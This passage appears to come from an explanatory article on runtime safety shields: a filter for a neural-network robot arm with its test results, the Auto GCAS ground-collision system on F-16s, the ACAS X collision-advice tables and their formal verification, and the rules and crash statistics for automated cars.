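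The shield checks short sequences of commands from the arm's neural network. It predicts where those commands will take the gripper and the object it is carrying, and measures the distance to every obstacle point recorded by the depth camera. It releases only the commands before the first one that would bring the arm too close. If the first command is unsafe, the arm moves up and away from the nearest obstacle point and the shield checks again. The target and the place where the arm must put it down don't count as obstacles, since the task requires touching them.

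Twenty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. That bound applies only to this carrot, this arm and obstacles like the one in the test. The simulated tests had 900 runs for each combination and used four networks to control the arm.

| Network controlling the arm | Runs with a violation, no shield | Runs with a violation, with shield | Tasks completed without a violation, no shield | Tasks completed without a violation, with shield |
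|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, trained on safe demonstrations | 52.6% | 6.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| π0.5, original | 71.1% | 22.7% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 14.8% |
| VLAct | 69.3% | 26.1% | 4.3% | 13.9% |

Even in the best case, the arm broke a safety rule in about one run in 16. At that rate, an arm would complete 20 runs in a row without a violation 28% of the time, so the real and simulated results don't contradict each other.

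The violation rate with the shield varied from 6.1% to 26.1%, depending on how often the network led the arm into situations the shield handles badly. Under a hard guarantee, the rate would be the same for every network. Without one, a developer who replaces the network has to repeat the tests.

The shield also prevented many violations, but the arm often still didn't finish its task. With the first network, violations fell by 46.5 percentage points, while safe completions rose by only 0.3 points. In about 68% of the shielded runs, the arm broke no rule but didn't finish its task. Wang and colleagues leave the balance between protection and task completion to future work.

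Computing speed was less of a problem. Filtering took 21 milliseconds on average, but recognising objects in the camera image took 171 milliseconds, during which a person moving at 2 m/s covers 34 centimetres.

### Pulling fighter aircraft away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which closely resembles a shield, has flown on fighter aircraft since 2014. It takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, typically because the pilot has lost consciousness or become disoriented. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

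The system locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it reduces the terrain ahead to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points and constantly calculates the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path would touch the profile, the system starts the manoeuvre. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

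This is a backup controller with a check on whether it still works, as in Bastani's shield.

By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s needs about 2.7 seconds to level out with a 5 g pull, and loses 140 metres of height in that time. If it first takes one second to roll its wings level, it loses another 100 metres, so the recovery has to start about 240 metres above the highest ground ahead. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened much earlier would keep interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last instant, which makes it permissive but leaves little room for errors in the map or the measured height.

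Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020. In one F-16, a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn, and the system had begun to level the aircraft by the time the student regained consciousness and joined the recovery.

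These are strong individual cases, but the formula for clean records doesn't apply to them because a list of saves leaves out failures. To estimate a failure rate, we would also need to count the crashes in which Auto GCAS was active but acted too late or not at all. The Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the system's developers, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions.

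Military customers seem convinced by the American system for preventing collisions with the ground. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2026) reported that Israel will install it on its F-16s.

A runtime safety system can therefore work in continuous space, at high speed, outside the laboratory. But avoiding the ground is an unusually easy problem, because the ground stays where the map shows it and the escape leads upwards into usually empty sky. The program doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour. A driver has no such escape, because even braking to a stop can cause a collision with the car behind.

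The same developers have built a second system to prevent collisions between aircraft, and a third that combines it with the ground system. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes the combined system as still near transition, years after the ground system entered service. Moving obstacles may be part of the reason for the delay, because the system can no longer assume that what it must avoid stays still.

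### Collision advice from a table

ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or avoid doing either. In the version for airliners, the advice comes from a table that engineers computed in advance on a discretised model, much like the shield of a grid world.

Five variables describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and the advice currently in force. The time variable keeps the table small by replacing the horizontal positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft with a single number. Forty values for each of the four continuous variables would make 2.56 million cells for every possible piece of advice, which a computer can easily handle.

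The model is a Markov decision process in which both aircraft may change their vertical speed at random. It assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert or a reversed instruction. The computation works backwards in time to find the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each cell. In flight, the program interpolates between neighbouring cells.

ACAS X weighs risks and advises pilots, unlike a shield with a hard guarantee, which blocks actions. Its designers accept a small risk to reduce false alarms, because pilots who hear too many may stop responding to them.

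Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the advice with a theorem prover. They first worked out when a given instruction keeps the aircraft apart, assuming the pilot follows it with a limited delay and acceleration and the other aircraft holds its course. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof covers continuous motion and every value of the variables, so it doesn't depend on the grid.

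Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from meeting, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of a g, the aircraft will be about 140 metres above the other when they meet, far more than the required 30. But if the other aircraft starts the same climb at the same moment, they will still be at the same altitude. The proof does not cover this case, and the system has to respond with new advice.

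When Jeannin and colleagues compared their proven conditions with the ACAS X table, they found counterexamples in which following the advice would lead to a near collision under the proof's assumptions. Some of these are less serious than they sound, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. The group's later work therefore also examined whether a safe correction remained possible. The checks were part of the system's development, so its engineers could use the findings while the table was still changing.

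So an optimised table can contain bad entries that its designers haven't noticed, even with five variables and an exact calculation. Having so few variables made it practical to search for those entries. Airspace is also mostly empty, so the basic problem involves only two aircraft, and they can nearly always change altitude. A car at a busy crossing may face ten road users at once and can't move up or down to avoid them.

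### Safety layers and crash records on the road

The automatic emergency brake, which Cano Córdoba's shield competed with, is the closest everyday counterpart to these systems. It handles situations in which something is directly ahead, one or two variables describe the danger, and full braking is the obvious response. Of all road situations, this one most resembles a dive towards the ground.

Regulators have put a similar calculation into law. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping covers the case in which a slower vehicle cuts in front of the automated car. The car has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at its present speed, is more than

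v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. For 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car covers 3.5 of those metres, relative to the other vehicle, before it brakes, and needs the remaining 8.3 to match speeds at 6 m/s². So the rule is the braking-distance rule of the cart and the wall, with a fixed reaction time. The duty applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

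If the gap is shorter than that, the regulation doesn't require the car to prevent an unavoidable crash, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety doesn't hold a car responsible for every crash. Authorities approve a car after track tests, road tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents, without requiring a proof. A manufacturer may meet the requirement with a shield or with a conventional controller that passes the tests and audit.

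A fleet's crash record is another kind of evidence, and the arithmetic for clean runs also applies to hours of driving. If a fleet drives T hours without a fatal accident, the 95% upper bound on its fatal accident rate is about 3/T per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, so a fleet would have to drive 3 million hours without one to show that it is at least as safe as people. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about four months to do this, and about 340 years to confirm the target of one fatal accident per billion hours.

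Minor crashes are far more common than serious ones, so researchers can compare their rates much sooner. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers used similar roads in similar weather and both sides count the same events. People often don't report a scraped bumper, while an automated car records every contact.

Even a fair comparison measures the safety of the whole vehicle, and a fleet may have few crashes because its planner drives gently and the shield rarely has to act. Suppose the shield intervenes once every 1,000 hours. Three million hours then contain only 3,000 interventions, and if none of them failed, the upper bound on the shield's failure rate is 0.1% per intervention. Some of those interventions were probably unnecessary, which further weakens the evidence.

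A car with a correct shield can still have a poor safety record because other drivers keep running into it, or because its camera misses people the shield would have braked for. In the second case, the proof would still be valid, but its assumption about perception would be false.

To measure the shield's effect, engineers have to compare drives with and without it, as Yoo and colleagues did in 90 runs each. Switching off a car's protection among real pedestrians would be irresponsible, but a company can record each intervention and simulate what the car would have done otherwise. The result then depends on how well the simulator predicts other road users, and it applies only to the software version tested. If an update changes the planner, the shield may face new situations, as happened when Wang and colleagues put the same shield behind four different networks.
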